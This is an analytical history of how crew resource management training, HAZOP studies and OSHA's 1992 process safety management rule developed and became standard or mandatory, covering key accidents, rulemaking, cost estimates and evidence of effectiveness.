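By the late 1990s, Helmreich and colleagues were presenting crew resource management as a way to manage errors, on the assumption that every crew will make some. In their example, a crew enters the wrong position into the flight computer, which then steers the aircraft toward high ground. A careful approach briefing, in which the crew spoke each entry aloud and verified it, would probably avoid the error. If it didn't, a cross-check before the computer acted on the entry should catch it. If the crew missed it again, watching the aircraft's actual position should let them correct the course in time. If that failed too, they would be relying on the ground proximity warning.

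### How the courses changed

Helmreich and colleagues call United's 1981 program the first comprehensive one in the United States. In *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*, Sellards reports that USAir dated its program to 1979, and the Dutch airline KLM was already teaching human factors in the late 1970s. Regular use therefore began between 1979 and 1981, depending on how much a course must cover to count as crew resource management training.

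United based its program on the Managerial Grid, a seminar that the psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton had developed to help business managers diagnose their own management style. Other airlines also borrowed from management training. Their early courses relied on psychological tests and general ideas about leadership, and gave pilots few specific examples of what to do in a cockpit. In one widely used game, crews imagined they were lost on the moon and ranked their supplies by importance. Most pilots accepted the training, but some denounced it as "charm school" or as an attempt to manipulate their personalities.

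Later courses dealt more with flying. Delta's program, typical of those in the second half of the 1980s, taught crews how to brief each other, keep track of their situation, cope with stress and break a chain of small errors. It treated the crew as a team, whereas the early courses had tried to correct individual pilots. Around this time "cockpit resource management" became "crew resource management". Pilots liked these courses better but still complained of "psycho-babble", and they especially disliked the word "synergy". In the early 1990s airlines added modules on automation and on the captain's role, and extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff. Some also wrote CRM behaviors into their checklists.

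Accounts of CRM often divide its history into generations. Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Whither CRM?*, list six, the latest dating from the early 2000s, but think that CRM actually developed more slowly and in a more piecemeal way. Working groups at a second NASA workshop, in 1986, concluded that separate CRM courses would eventually disappear because the ideas would be part of all flight training, but forty years later CRM is still a legally required subject with a growing syllabus.

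### From a voluntary program to a rule

On August 16, 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed after taking off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted, killing 154 people aboard and two on the ground. Both pilots' CRM training had consisted of three and a half hours of ground school four years earlier. In their most recent simulator sessions, the airline had trained and checked each of them as an individual.

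In June 1988 the NTSB went further and asked all airlines operating under part 121 of the aviation regulations, which covers the larger carriers, to make sure their training included simulator or aircraft exercises (Recommendation A-88-71). The exercises were to require the whole crew to coordinate and let an evaluator judge how well they did it.

The FAA had started on the subject by then. Eleven days after the crash, its administrator met chief pilots and airline executives in Kansas City to discuss, among other things, how crews performed. The meeting led to a joint task force of government, airlines and pilots' organizations, which recommended that the FAA require CRM training and adopt a special regulation letting airlines try new training methods. In *Advanced Qualification Program* (1990) the FAA explained that it had put the special regulation first because it lacked the resources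 to carry out all the recommendations at once and expected to learn from a voluntary program. Five commenters protested that the task force had meant its recommendations as a package.

The FAA adopted the Advanced Qualification Program (AQP) on October 2, 1990. An airline that joins may design its own curriculum, drop the fixed number of training hours that the ordinary rules prescribe, and move people on when they show that they are proficient. If the data show no loss of skill, it may also lengthen the intervals between training sessions. In return, it must teach and evaluate CRM and train its crews together in the simulator. The FAA had first planned to leave security and hazardous materials training out of the program, but it included both after seventeen commenters objected, some of them because a yearly cycle in those subjects would have eliminated the savings that made joining worthwhile.

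The larger airlines joined, but many smaller ones did not, although they had the same problem. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a 1988 report on commuter airlines, had noted that several recent accident investigations cited problems with cockpit resource management rather than with the pilots' flying ability or their equipment. In October 1993, one of the FAA's own flight inspection aircraft crashed. According to a later FAA study of flight inspection crews, the NTSB cited ineffective CRM as a cause and recommended the training that the FAA described in its advisory circular.

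On December 13, 1994, the FAA proposed to make CRM training compulsory, and published the final rule on December 20, 1995. The rule covered part 121 airlines as well as commuter operators whose aircraft needed two pilots or had ten or more seats. From March 19, 1998, no airline could use a pilot or flight engineer who had not completed an approved initial course, and from March 19, 1999, the same applied to flight attendants and dispatchers. The rule required training for more than 76,000 flight crew and 84,000 others.

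| Date | CRM at the larger US airlines |
| --- | --- |
| First workable form | Late 1970s |
| First regular use | 1979 (USAir) to 1981 (United) |
| Published industry guide | By October 1990 (FAA advisory circular) |
| Legal requirement | December 20, 1995 |
| Compliance deadline | March 19, 1998, for flight crew; March 19, 1999, for flight attendants and dispatchers |

The Northwest crash counts as a trigger accident because it happened before the FAA proposed the rule, and the FAA cited it, along with the NTSB's recommendation, when explaining the rule. Flight 173 does not count because the FAA's account of the background starts in December 1986 and does not mention it. The rule came more than eight years after the Northwest crash. By then the practice had been spreading for a decade and a half with help from NASA, which has no power to regulate airlines.

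The FAA aimed the rule at the operators, mostly smaller ones, that it expected never to adopt CRM training voluntarily. It estimated that 35% of the larger airlines' pilots were already getting the training through the AQP. Other pilots had taken it in voluntary programs outside the AQP, and the rule allowed credit for that training.

The FAA received only seventeen comments, and none of the commenters it named was an insurer. Few opposed CRM itself. A trade association for small operators objected to the cost of putting 10-to-19-seat commuters under the larger airlines' training rules. One individual thought that CRM could not be defined and that any attempt to formalize it went against its spirit. The pilots' union, the flight attendants' unions and the psychology department of the University of Texas all wanted the FAA to move faster, whereas the pressure over TCAS had been to slow down.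 The FAA kept its deadlines so that airlines could fit the new course into their regular training cycle.

### Why the rule sets no minimum hours

The 1994 proposal would have required a minimum number of hours of CRM training, such as 8 hours of initial training for flight attendants. Most of the airlines and training companies that commented disliked this requirement. United supported the rest of the proposal but called the idea of programmed hours "bankrupt", arguing that no training professional judges a course by its length. The Air Transport Association wanted airlines to train people until they were proficient, and the Regional Airline Association wanted to fold CRM into existing training. But the pilots' union saw the proposed hours as a minimum to build on, and one individual asked for 24 classroom hours and at least 5 in a full-motion simulator.

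The FAA removed the hours requirement. It would instead approve each program based on whether its design could meet its stated objectives, considering teaching methods, class sizes, use of simulators, feedback and how the airline measured results, as well as hours. This was consistent with the AQP, which had replaced prescribed hours with planned hours five years earlier. The FAA also declined to write its three components of CRM training into the rule, reasoning that there was more than one way to meet the objectives. The regulation itself required "approved" CRM training, so what that meant depended on whoever approved the program.

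The FAA's decision not to require a fixed number of hours is defensible. A fixed number would have been easy to enforce, but an airline could have met it with a film and an uninterested instructor. Without a required number, though, inspectors have to judge the quality of the training, and several commenters who opposed fixed hours warned that inspectors would need special training to do that. The FAA agreed, and said it was setting up a course for inspectors and had put guidance in their handbook.

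### Measuring the effect

Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) observed in *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?* that people had been asking since 1979 whether the training worked. They argued that checking whether airlines crash less often after introducing the training will never give a firm answer, because accidents are too rare and the courses differ too much from each other.

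The FAA counted 17 accidents at the larger airlines from 1984 through 1993 in which poor crew coordination was a probable cause, in about 61.6 million flights. If CRM training prevented a quarter of such accidents, about 13 would be expected in the next ten years with the same number of flights. But even if the training did nothing, chance alone would produce 13 or fewer in about one decade out of five. Ten years of accident data from the whole industry therefore could not show whether the training worked, and other conditions would have changed during those years too. Reports of lesser incidents don't help much either, because pilots file them voluntarily and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

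Researchers therefore looked at behavior and attitudes. In a line audit, an observer rides in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records how the crew works together, with no consequences for the pilots. Helmreich and colleagues consider this better evidence than a simulator check, where crews know that their performance counts and can put on good teamwork for the day. In the audits, training that included LOFT and regular refreshers changed behavior in the desired direction. In surveys at a number of organizations, attitudes toward cockpit management also improved, and crews rated the courses effective and important.

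These findings have limits, some of which the researchers reported themselves. A small group of pilots at every airline rejected CRM, and remedial training did little for them. Even pilots who endorsed CRM often ignored particular lessons on the job, such as the advice to switch to manual flight when busy instead of reprogramming the computer. Much of the evidence also comes from one group at the University of Texas, which worked under NASA and FAA grants and helped to shape the later courses, so independent replication would be valuable.

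The improvement also faded. When the group surveyed pilots again several years after their first course, acceptance of the basic ideas had declined, even at airlines that gave refresher training. The researchers could only guess at the reasons, but they suspected weak support from management, check pilots who failed to reinforce the training, and courses broadened so much to suit flight attendants and other staff that they had lost their original purpose. Pilots typically described CRM as training to make them work together better. That is true, but it omits the reason for working together, which is to catch errors.

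Airlines bought CRM courses from each other, but even within the United States these had less effect than courses an airline built around its own operations. Koenig (1997), in *FAA Identifies CRM-related Issues and Training Needs in Flight-inspection Missions*, reported that the study following the crash of an FAA aircraft also recommended tailoring the training to the organization's own operations.

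CRM training had much worse results abroad. Helmreich and colleagues explained this with the national differences described by the Dutch scientist Geert Hofstede. Telling a first officer to challenge the captain may achieve nothing where people defer strongly to authority, as Hofstede's work suggests they do in China and many Latin American countries. The same countries may accept the message about teamwork more readily, because many of them put the group's goals first. Pilots in countries that prefer clear rules, such as Greece and Korea, may accept CRM more easily when it is presented as required procedures. American pilots, by this account, are more flexible but follow standard procedures less closely, which may partly explain why they often leave checklists unfinished. Malaysian Airlines responded by making national culture part of its own course.

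There is fairly good evidence that CRM training changes what crews do for a time, at least in the countries it was designed for, but very little direct evidence about its effect on accidents. The FAA still had to justify the 1995 rule. It estimated that the rule would cost the part 121 airlines about $230 million over ten years, and that preventing all the coordination accidents that might otherwise happen would be worth $305 million. The training therefore had to prevent more than 75% of them to pay for itself. The Small Business Administration, which represents small firms within the government, complained that the original estimate had assumed complete success. The FAA answered that it did not expect complete success. This was a good reply for commuter operators, where the training needed to be only 4% effective, but the FAA offered no evidence that 75% was achievable for the larger airlines.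 It could call the rule as a whole worthwhile only because it included the benefits at the smaller operators, where the costs were low.

### GAO's criticism

In November 1997, four months before the first deadline, GAO reported on the FAA's oversight of the training in *Human Factors* (1997). The report covered 169 accidents at major airlines that the NTSB had investigated in detail between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those the crew did not use CRM principles correctly. One was the crash of a USAir jet at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994, which killed 37 people. The captain gave a wrong order when the wind suddenly changed, and the first officer did not question it.

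GAO used the figures to show how much CRM matters. They also show that having a CRM program means little, because USAir had run one for fifteen years when its jet crashed at Charlotte, and the Northwest pilots at Detroit had taken a CRM course.

GAO's main complaint was that the guidance for airlines training under the traditional rules was ambiguous and gave inspectors no standard to measure a course against. Under the AQP, by contrast, the FAA prescribed a process for building a curriculum, and inspectors could check whether an airline had followed it. Eight of the ten major airlines planned to move all their pilots to the AQP, but some of those pilots would stay under the traditional rules for up to eight years. GAO recommended that the FAA require a process for designing the courses, with measurable criteria. The FAA said it would address this in a general rewrite of its training rules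 and had a proposal ready in April 2002. After many further delays, the new rules still had no date, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

### Smaller operators, 2011

The 1995 rule left out most charter, air-taxi and air-ambulance operators, which fly under part 135 of the regulations. The FAA proposed to include them in May 2009 after reviewing 268 of their accidents between 1998 and 2008. It judged that 24 of the accidents, which killed 83 people, were directly related to ineffective CRM. A third of the 24 happened in Alaska. Fourteen involved only one pilot, so the FAA extended the training to pilots who fly alone, since they may still need to make good use of a controller, a passenger or their own time.

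The FAA issued its final rule on crew resource management training in January 2011 and gave operators until March 22, 2013 to comply. The rule also addressed NTSB recommendations going back to 1995. All seven commenters broadly supported it. The NTSB persuaded the FAA to make each operator train its own new hires, even those who had taken the course elsewhere, because these operators' work varies so much. A training company asked for a minimum number of training hours, and the FAA again refused.

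The FAA compared accident rates, which Helmreich's group had advised against. It reported in the Federal Register that airline accidents with causes relevant to CRM were 11.65% less frequent after 1997 than in the ten years before, and fatal ones 25% less frequent. It acknowledged that there were too few accidents for either change to be statistically significant. Taken at face value, both figures are far below the 75% that the FAA had calculated in 1995 for the larger airlines. The comparison may understate the benefit of CRM, because many crews had taken the training before 1998 and the earlier period already includes part of that benefit. It may also overstate the benefit, because TCAS and other improvements arrived in the same years.

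The FAA treated the 25% as an upper bound on what the training could achieve, but used it for the main benefit estimate of $32 million over ten years, against costs of $13 million. The rule would still have paid for itself at about 10%, or by preventing two deaths and one serious injury in a decade. The agency also argued that the nine operators it had surveyed must have thought CRM worth the money, since all of them already taught it. Those nine were not representative, because the FAA estimated that 1,559 of the 1,625 operators did not teach CRM. The 2011 rule is therefore much more clearly the cause of new training than the 1995 rule.

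Later research has not settled whether CRM training improves safety. Pollitt and colleagues cite two large reviews, covering aviation and other fields, which found that trainees liked the training and reported better attitudes and behavior. Neither review could determine whether it made organizations safer, and few people have tried to find out since. Pollitt and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, but they include working captains who teach and examine CRM. They write that regulators list many topics for the mandated training but say little about what to teach under each, and add more topics after accidents. They also describe many courses as a "checkbox" exercise of recycled slides or online modules that pilots complete alone.

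## Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), 1960s to 2001

The FAA made CRM training compulsory, though it left much about the training open. HAZOP became standard in the process industries without such a rule. Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British chemical company, developed the method in the 1960s, and few people outside the company learned it before 1974. Lihou wrote in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time* that by about 1990 few people in the process industries could be unaware of HAZOP, and most had taken part in a study.

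### How a study works

A HAZOP team reviews a plant on paper, usually once the detailed engineering drawings are firm. The members come from several disciplines, and an independent leader who knows the technique runs the meetings. They work like this:

1. They divide the plant into sections, called nodes. A node might be one pipe with its pump and valves.
2. They state the design intention of the node, meaning what it is supposed to do, with figures for flow, pressure and temperature.
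3. They combine a guide word (no, more, less, reverse, as well as, other than) with one of these quantities to get a deviation, such as "no flow" or "more pressure".
4. For each credible deviation they look for causes and work out the consequences.
5. They list the safeguards already in the design. If these seem inadequate, they record an action and make someone responsible for it.

A deviation is different from its cause. Lihoutech's *Hazard & Operability Studies* gives the example of a cooling system, where a stop in the circulation is a deviation and a failed pump is one possible cause. A team that starts from the deviation has to look for other causes too.

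ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, guidance from the British Ministry of Defence, has a simple example, a line that carries fuel from a tanker to a ship. Fuel flows from the tanker's storage tank through a pump, with a filter and a hand-operated valve on each side of the pump, and then through a flexible hose to the ship. The design intention is to move 500 liters a minute at the temperature of the surroundings and at no more than 3 bar above atmospheric pressure. Applied to this line, the guide words give deviations like these:

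| Guide word | Deviation |
| --- | --- |
| No | No fuel flows |
| More | Fuel leaves the tanker faster than 500 liters a minute |
| Less | Fuel arrives too slowly |
| Reverse | Fuel runs back out of the ship's pipe |
| As well as | Water or dirt arrives with the fuel |
| Other than | The tanker delivers the wrong liquid |

Here is one complete row of the study, for "no flow":

| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
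| Deviation | No flow |
| Cause | Someone has left the valve on the pump's inlet closed |
| Consequences | No fuel reaches the ship. The pump runs dry, which could damage it and let fuel leak into the sea, with a fire if anything ignites it |
| Existing safeguards | The operator's knowledge and training; a stop button beside the pump, for use if it leaks or gets noisy |
| Action | Fit a cut-out that stops the pump when it runs dry |

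Both existing safeguards depend on the operator, who may be the person who left the valve closed, but the cut-out works even if nobody is paying attention.

"No flow" has other causes, and the team gives each its own row. If the outlet valve is closed, the pump pumps against a closed line and overheats, so the team asks for a checklist of valve positions. Under "reverse flow", fuel could siphon back when the crew disconnects the hose, so the team recommends a non-return valve. Under "more flow", the hose could burst. This is unlikely because the hose is rated for 7 bar and the pump can produce only 3, but the team still asks for a spill plan and a review of the ship's firefighting equipment.

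The published example has no row for an overfilled tank. The ship's tank holds 20 cubic meters and takes 40 minutes to fill from empty, and the tanker carries enough to fill it two and a half times. The crew measures the level and stops the pump by hand. A team would probably find the overfilling hazard under "more level", but only if it also studied the ship's tank.

Applying every guide word to every quantity would waste a lot of time, so a good leader decides beforehand which combinations make sense. In *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, Crawley (2018) gives a grid of 15 quantities and 7 guide words for one part of an oil-drilling operation. He keeps 39 of the 105 combinations and marks one more with a question mark.

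### Inside ICI, 1964 to 1974

ICI's new plants of the 1960s were larger and ran at higher temperatures than its old ones, so a leak did more harm. They were also hard to start up. Crawley recalls that a para-xylene plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and that ICI abandoned a vinyl acetate plant within six months of starting it.

The company already had a questioning technique called critical examination. It came from method study, which looks for better ways to do a job by analyzing how people do it. Its users asked what each step achieved, and how, when, where and why. Ken Gee, a production manager, applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. According to C&I's *Safety first* (2016), a team of three met three days a week for four months. They found many hazards and operating problems that the designers would otherwise have missed.

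Crawley dates the phenol study to 1964, while Royer, a chemical engineer who wrote a reference article on HAZOP, dates the method's invention to 1965. Crawley thinks the phenol study was only the starting point. He says the fully developed method was first used in 1968, on a boiler plant, under Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell, whom he considers its real originators.

Many people credit Trevor Kletz with HAZOP instead. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' history *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues* does so when it describes ICI's Australian plants. Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz* corrects this. Kletz was running existing plants at the time and, by his own account, took little interest in the new one. He later became the method's chief promoter.

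Trevor Kletz's division of ICI had fatal fires in 1965, 1966 and 1967. Until then it had left safety to people Kletz (2006) describes in *How We Changed the Safety Culture* as "elderly foremen, retired army officers and graduates in non-technical subjects". On January 1, 1968, he became its safety adviser, an unusual job at the time for an experienced plant manager. He began by estimating how likely each dangerous task was to kill someone, so that he could deal with the worst first. But nobody could calculate a risk they had not thought of. HAZOP could supply the list of hazards, and Bert Lawley, an expert leader of such studies, joined Kletz's group.

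ICI's divisions ran their own technical affairs, and head office did not order them to use the method. Kletz's team, which never had more than eight people including secretaries, could only persuade them. In 1968 Kletz started a monthly newsletter with 30 readers, and by 1982 it had several thousand, many of them outside the company. Even so, ICI's *Safety Newsletter No.96* included an item on whether readers knew the difference between a HAZOP and a hazard analysis.

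Fires, explosions and toxic leaks at ICI killed about 4 people per 100 million working hours in 1969 and about 0.2 by the end of the 1970s. HAZOP was responsible for only part of this drop, because Kletz's group made other changes too. It improved how plants prepared equipment for maintenance, since poor preparation had caused the worst of the three fires, and it sent inspectors to watch the testing of alarms and automatic shutdowns.

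### Flixborough and the spread outside ICI

Lawley described the method in the fourth issue of *Chemical Engineering Progress* for 1974. The journal is monthly, so this was about two months before the accident usually credited with making HAZOP popular.

On June 1, 1974, a cloud of cyclohexane exploded at the Nypro chemical plant near Flixborough in eastern England and killed 28 people. It was a Saturday, and many more would probably have died on a working day. Shortly after the explosion, also in 1974, the Institution of Chemical Engineers ran the first HAZOP course outside ICI, with ICI staff as tutors. The course was fully booked.

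ASEMS Online, Lihoutech and Royer all date the method's wide use in the chemical industry from Flixborough. They give no figures for the years before and after, and Lawley's paper and the course would probably have persuaded some people to use HAZOP without the accident. The lack of a HAZOP was also not the obvious lesson of Flixborough, which involved a hasty modification to the plant that managers approved when no senior mechanical engineer was on site. Kletz concluded that someone competent should review every change before the plant makes it, and that plants should hold less dangerous material in the first place. He found it much harder to persuade people to hold less material than to use HAZOP. The course was most likely full because Flixborough frightened managers into looking for some way to find hazards, and ICI had one ready to teach.

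ICI's willingness to share also mattered. Kletz describes the company as very liberal with safety information, and its staff wrote most of the published guides. Two employees, Knowlton and Shipley, wrote one in 1976. The Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, based its 1977 guide on their work, and that guide became the standard reference. Knowlton wrote another for an engineering firm in 1981, and Kletz published the first book on the subject in 1983.

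The method also spread through ICI's subsidiaries and contracts. ICI's Australian subsidiary carried out the country's first HAZOP studies in 1976, using notes that Kletz had circulated. When it hired the German firm Linde in 1980 to build a petrochemical plant, the contract required the studies, although no regulator had asked for them. The offshore oil industry adopted the method in the late 1970s.

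The International Electrotechnical Commission did not publish an international HAZOP standard until 2001. That standard, IEC 61882, is an application guide for many industries and types of system, and a second edition replaced it in 2016 (Primatech, *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882*, 2017).

### What the law asked for

The Health and Safety at Work Act, the United Kingdom's main safety statute, became law in July 1974, weeks after the Flixborough explosion, although Parliament had been considering it before then. It requires employers to keep workers and the public safe so far as is reasonably practicable, but does not specify how a chemical company should look for hazards.

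In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin over nearby towns. The European Community responded with a directive in 1982, which Britain implemented through regulations in 1984. Operators had to identify how their plants could cause a major accident and show that they had taken adequate precautions, and those holding the largest quantities of dangerous substances had to write a safety report. Operators could choose among several methods of analysis. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022) counts about a dozen structured analyses of this kind, including HAZOP.

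British regulators came closest to requiring HAZOP in the offshore industry. In 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Regulations made in 1992 required operators to submit a safety case, a document showing that the risks to workers were as low as reasonably practicable. This meant showing that any further precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth. The official guide to the regulations asked for hazard identification. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues called HAZOP "an expected choice of tool" for part of that work in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*.

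An operator could lawfully have used another method, but it would have had to persuade the regulator that this method was as good as HAZOP, which had a published guide that most of its competitors followed. Doing the HAZOP was surely easier. Soon afterwards, Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore companies for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces British safety law. Most saw the HAZOP's role in a safety case as evidence of good engineering practice. Only a small minority relied on it to identify all the process accidents they needed to consider when calculating risk.

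In the United States, the process safety management rule of 1992 lists HAZOP among several accepted methods. On the five dates the method looks like this:

| Date | HAZOP |
| --- | --- |
| First workable form | 1964 (phenol plant) to 1968 (boiler plant) |
| First regular use | From about 1968 inside ICI; after 1974 elsewhere |
| Published industry guide | 1977 (Chemical Industries Association); 2001 (IEC 61882) |
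| Legal requirement | None for HAZOP itself in Britain or the United States |
| Compliance deadline | None |

Flixborough cannot count as a trigger accident because there was no HAZOP requirement for it to trigger, but the course was full, which is fair evidence that the accident increased demand. Regulators began to expect HAZOP about 15 years after the trade association's guide, when many companies already had procedures for it. Neither Kletz nor Crawley gives insurers a role. Most of the credit belongs to ICI's engineers, who developed the method, tested it and then taught it to other companies.

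Kletz writes that good practice at ICI "spread by example and diffusion rather than by command", and that people were therefore also free to abandon it. After he retired in 1982, some of his innovations gradually lapsed.

### Whether the studies are any good

Some plants benefited from a HAZOP. In 1977 ICI's Australian company and an unrelated American company bought the same design for a polypropylene plant. The Australians spent about a year on a HAZOP, started up without process problems and made acceptable product from the first day. The Americans decided against a study, started up 18 months late and had great difficulty making product that met the specification. This comparison covers only two plants, which may have differed in other ways, and comes from people at the company that did well. Still, it helps explain why companies paid for the studies without being required to.

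Studies also found hazards that were easy to overlook. On one offshore platform, Lihou's team noticed that a line had two valves in series, but the operating instructions mentioned only one. Operators probably left the other open, so accidentally opening the first could release hot oil. On the Clyde platform in the North Sea, a drilling study in 1984 showed that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a vessel that separates gas from drilling mud, and the designers made the seal deeper. A seal of this kind failed on the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010. Crawley believes the Clyde findings could have limited the damage there, and perhaps saved the rig.

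HSE had commissioned the survey to find out whether it could check the quality of the HAZOPs it was receiving. Rushton and colleagues interviewed seven of the ten companies and sent all ten a questionnaire. They chose the companies to cover a range of sizes and types, so the ten are not a statistical sample. A large majority had altered the 1977 guide for their own use, and the researchers could not tell whether the changes were improvements.

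The differences mattered most in record-keeping. Some companies wrote down only the problems that led to an action and left out hazards that the team thought the design already covered, so nobody could check afterwards whether the team had relied on, for example, a relief valve that was too small. The researchers concluded that incomplete records substantially undermined any attempt at quality control. They also found some procedures weak on start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which are likely to be more dangerous than steady running.

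Companies also disagreed about when to hold a study. For modifications, some left the decision to the project's own engineer, although the size of a change is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Rushton and colleagues rejected some people's view that years of safe operation made a study of an existing plant unnecessary, and a simple calculation supports them. On the scale that Lihou used offshore, an accident that could kill one person should happen less than once in 1,000 years. A platform where such an accident happened once a century on average, ten times the limit, would still have about an 86% chance of going 15 years without one.

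Crawley describes a decline in the quality of HAZOP studies during the 1980s. Many study leaders had only a few days' exposure to the method and read out guide words one after another, including combinations that made no sense. Some companies held a study because they thought they had to, then did not write it up or carry out its actions. Others treated batch processes, which run in separate steps, as if they were continuous, and missed hazards specific to particular steps. The Institution of Chemical Engineers published a best-practice guide in 2000, partly to restore consistency. In 2018 Crawley still saw some evidence that companies regarded the study as a necessary evil.

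Lihou viewed departures from the 1977 guide more favorably. He thought leaders who followed it "slavishly" often failed to ask whether the basic design was sound, and by the time a detailed study revealed such a fault, changing the design could cost too much. He recommended an earlier, simpler review of the main equipment. He and Crawley are partly describing different cases, since departing from the guide can improve a study under an experienced leader and ruin it under an untrained one.

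Even a well-run study misses hazards. The same scenario often comes up under more than one guide word, and Crawley uses this to estimate the chance of missing it altogether. If a team overlooks a given hazard 10% of the time, a second chance to find it should reduce that to 1%. This assumes that the two chances are independent, but often they are not, because asking twice does not help if nobody in the room knows the relevant fact. In one of Crawley's examples, the spring in a drain valve was so stiff that the valve could never open. The drawing showed only a standard symbol for a non-return valve, not its type, and no guide word would have revealed the spring.

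HAZOP also concentrates on single failures, so a team can miss an accident that needs two things to go wrong together. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, add that it handles human error and organizational failure poorly, and that many accidents have followed scenarios nobody thought of during the analysis. Teams tire and think much less productively after a morning's session, so the usual advice is to meet for only half a day, and a thorough study can take months. Measuring what share of hazards a typical study finds would require a complete list of the plant's hazards, which is what the study is trying to produce.

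Researchers have been trying to automate HAZOP since the 1970s, but according to Taylor's *Automated HAZOP revisited*, the programs have not replaced the expensive manual method. Only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios one program produced were correct and useful, although developers of other programs claim much better results. Kletz was impressed by some of this work but warned that a program uses only the drawings, while someone on a team may know about a condition that no drawing shows.

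Pasman and Rogers recommend watching for near misses and upsets in the running plant to find scenarios the HAZOP missed. Operators see these events first, but they usually know little about their plant's HAZOP and sometimes have no access to it.

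## Process safety management, 1984 to 1992

A HAZOP study describes a plant as it was when the team finished. Afterwards, the company may install a bigger pump, a relief valve may corrode, and the operators on the team may change jobs. Process safety management (PSM) adds duties to keep the study up to date and act on its findings. In 1992 OSHA imposed these duties on American plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, and gave workers the right to see their plant's hazard analyses.

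### What the rule requires

OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) covers any process that contains at least a threshold quantity of a listed toxic or reactive chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of a flammable liquid or gas. The threshold is as low as 100 pounds for the most dangerous substances. OSHA set thresholds for explosive substances by calculating how much would produce a damaging pressure wave 100 meters away, and for toxic ones by modeling how a gas cloud would spread during an hour-long leak.

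The rule has 14 elements:

| Element | What the employer must do |
| --- | --- |
| Employee participation | Write a plan for consulting workers and give them access to the hazard analyses |
| Process safety information | Collect the facts about the chemicals, the technology and the equipment |
| Process hazard analysis | Have a team work out what could go wrong, and resolve its recommendations |
| Operating procedures | Write instructions for start-up, normal running, shutdown and emergencies |
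| Training | Teach operators the procedures and the hazards |
| Contractors | Tell contractors about the hazards and check that they work safely |
| Pre-startup safety review | Check new or modified equipment before using it |
| Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and repair the equipment that holds or controls the chemicals |
| Hot work permit | Authorize welding and similar work near the process |
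| Management of change | Review changes before making them |
| Incident investigation | Investigate accidents, and near misses that could have been serious |
| Emergency planning and response | Prepare for leaks, fires and evacuations |
| Compliance audits | Check the whole system at least every three years |
| Trade secrets | Give people the information they need for this work even if it is secret |

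The 14 elements are mostly paperwork and procedure, with very little about specific equipment. OSHA had inspected chemical plants in the mid-1980s and concluded that detailed specifications would "freeze technology". A plant must have a written procedure for reviewing changes, for example, but the plant decides what goes in it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association and several oil companies preferred this approach. It leaves inspectors with much the same difficulty as CRM training does, because a plant can have all 14 elements on paper and do none of them well.

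### One change to a plant

Suppose engineers at a plant want more output from a reactor, so they plan to replace its feed pump, which delivers 100 gallons a minute, with one that delivers 150. Each pump's flow stays the same however high the pressure gets. The reactor's relief valve, which opens if the pressure gets too high, can discharge up to 120 gallons a minute.

1. Management of change comes first. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, so fitting an identical pump would need no review. The larger pump does need one. Before installing it, the engineers must record the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who has to approve it.
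2. To judge the effect on safety, they go back to the hazard analysis. It should already say that the pressure rises if someone closes the reactor's outlet, and that the relief valve is the safeguard. With the old pump that was correct. With the new one, 30 gallons a minute would have nowhere to go and the reactor could burst. The plant needs a larger relief valve, although nobody had planned to touch the valve at all.
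3. Mechanical integrity covers the years after that. The plant has to confirm that the new valve is the right one and install it properly, then test it at regular intervals, keep records and correct any fault.

If a plant installed a new pump without reviewing the change, its old relief valve could pass a test every year and still be too small. Without testing, a valve of the right size could rust shut while still being listed in the hazard analysis. Under other elements of process safety management, the plant must also correct its drawings, tell the operators about the new pump and carry out a pre-startup review.

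### From Bhopal to Pasadena

On the night of December 2 to 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The preamble to OSHA's process safety management rule gives a death toll of more than 2,000, and later estimates are much higher. OSHA investigated the American producers and users of the chemical and found that its own standards dealt mainly with routine exposure and did not cover precautions against a large release. Apart from those standards, it had only a general clause requiring employers to protect workers from serious hazards, and it needed industry standards to support any citation under that clause.

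In August 1985 a plant at Institute, West Virginia, released toxic chemicals and injured 135 people. OSHA responded with special inspections of a small part of the chemical industry. It concluded from them that inspectors had to examine how a plant was managed as well as its physical condition.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985, in response to Bhopal, to publish technical guidance on preventing major accidents. The Chemical Manufacturers Association wrote a report on process safety management for its members. Organization Resources Counselors (ORC), an industry consulting group, drew up recommended practices, and the American Petroleum Institute (API) published its own, Recommended Practice 750, in 1990. New Jersey, Delaware and California had process safety laws before OSHA issued a rule.

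On October 23, 1989, flammable gas escaped from a plastics plant at the Phillips 66 complex in Pasadena, Texas, and exploded, killing 23 people by the usual count. OSHA's preamble gives 24, but it also quotes the United Steelworkers' total of 40 deaths at Pasadena and at Channelview, where an explosion killed 17 people the next year. That total is consistent with 23 deaths at Pasadena. A contractor had been working near the leak, so OSHA commissioned a study of contract labor in the petrochemical industry.

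OSHA published its proposal on July 17, 1990, nine months after the Phillips explosion. Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* (1990) presents the explosion as the reason OSHA began to tighten its oversight, but the special inspections had started four years earlier. In those four years, however, OSHA issued inspection directives without proposing a rule, and the explosion is the best explanation for why it proposed one in 1990.

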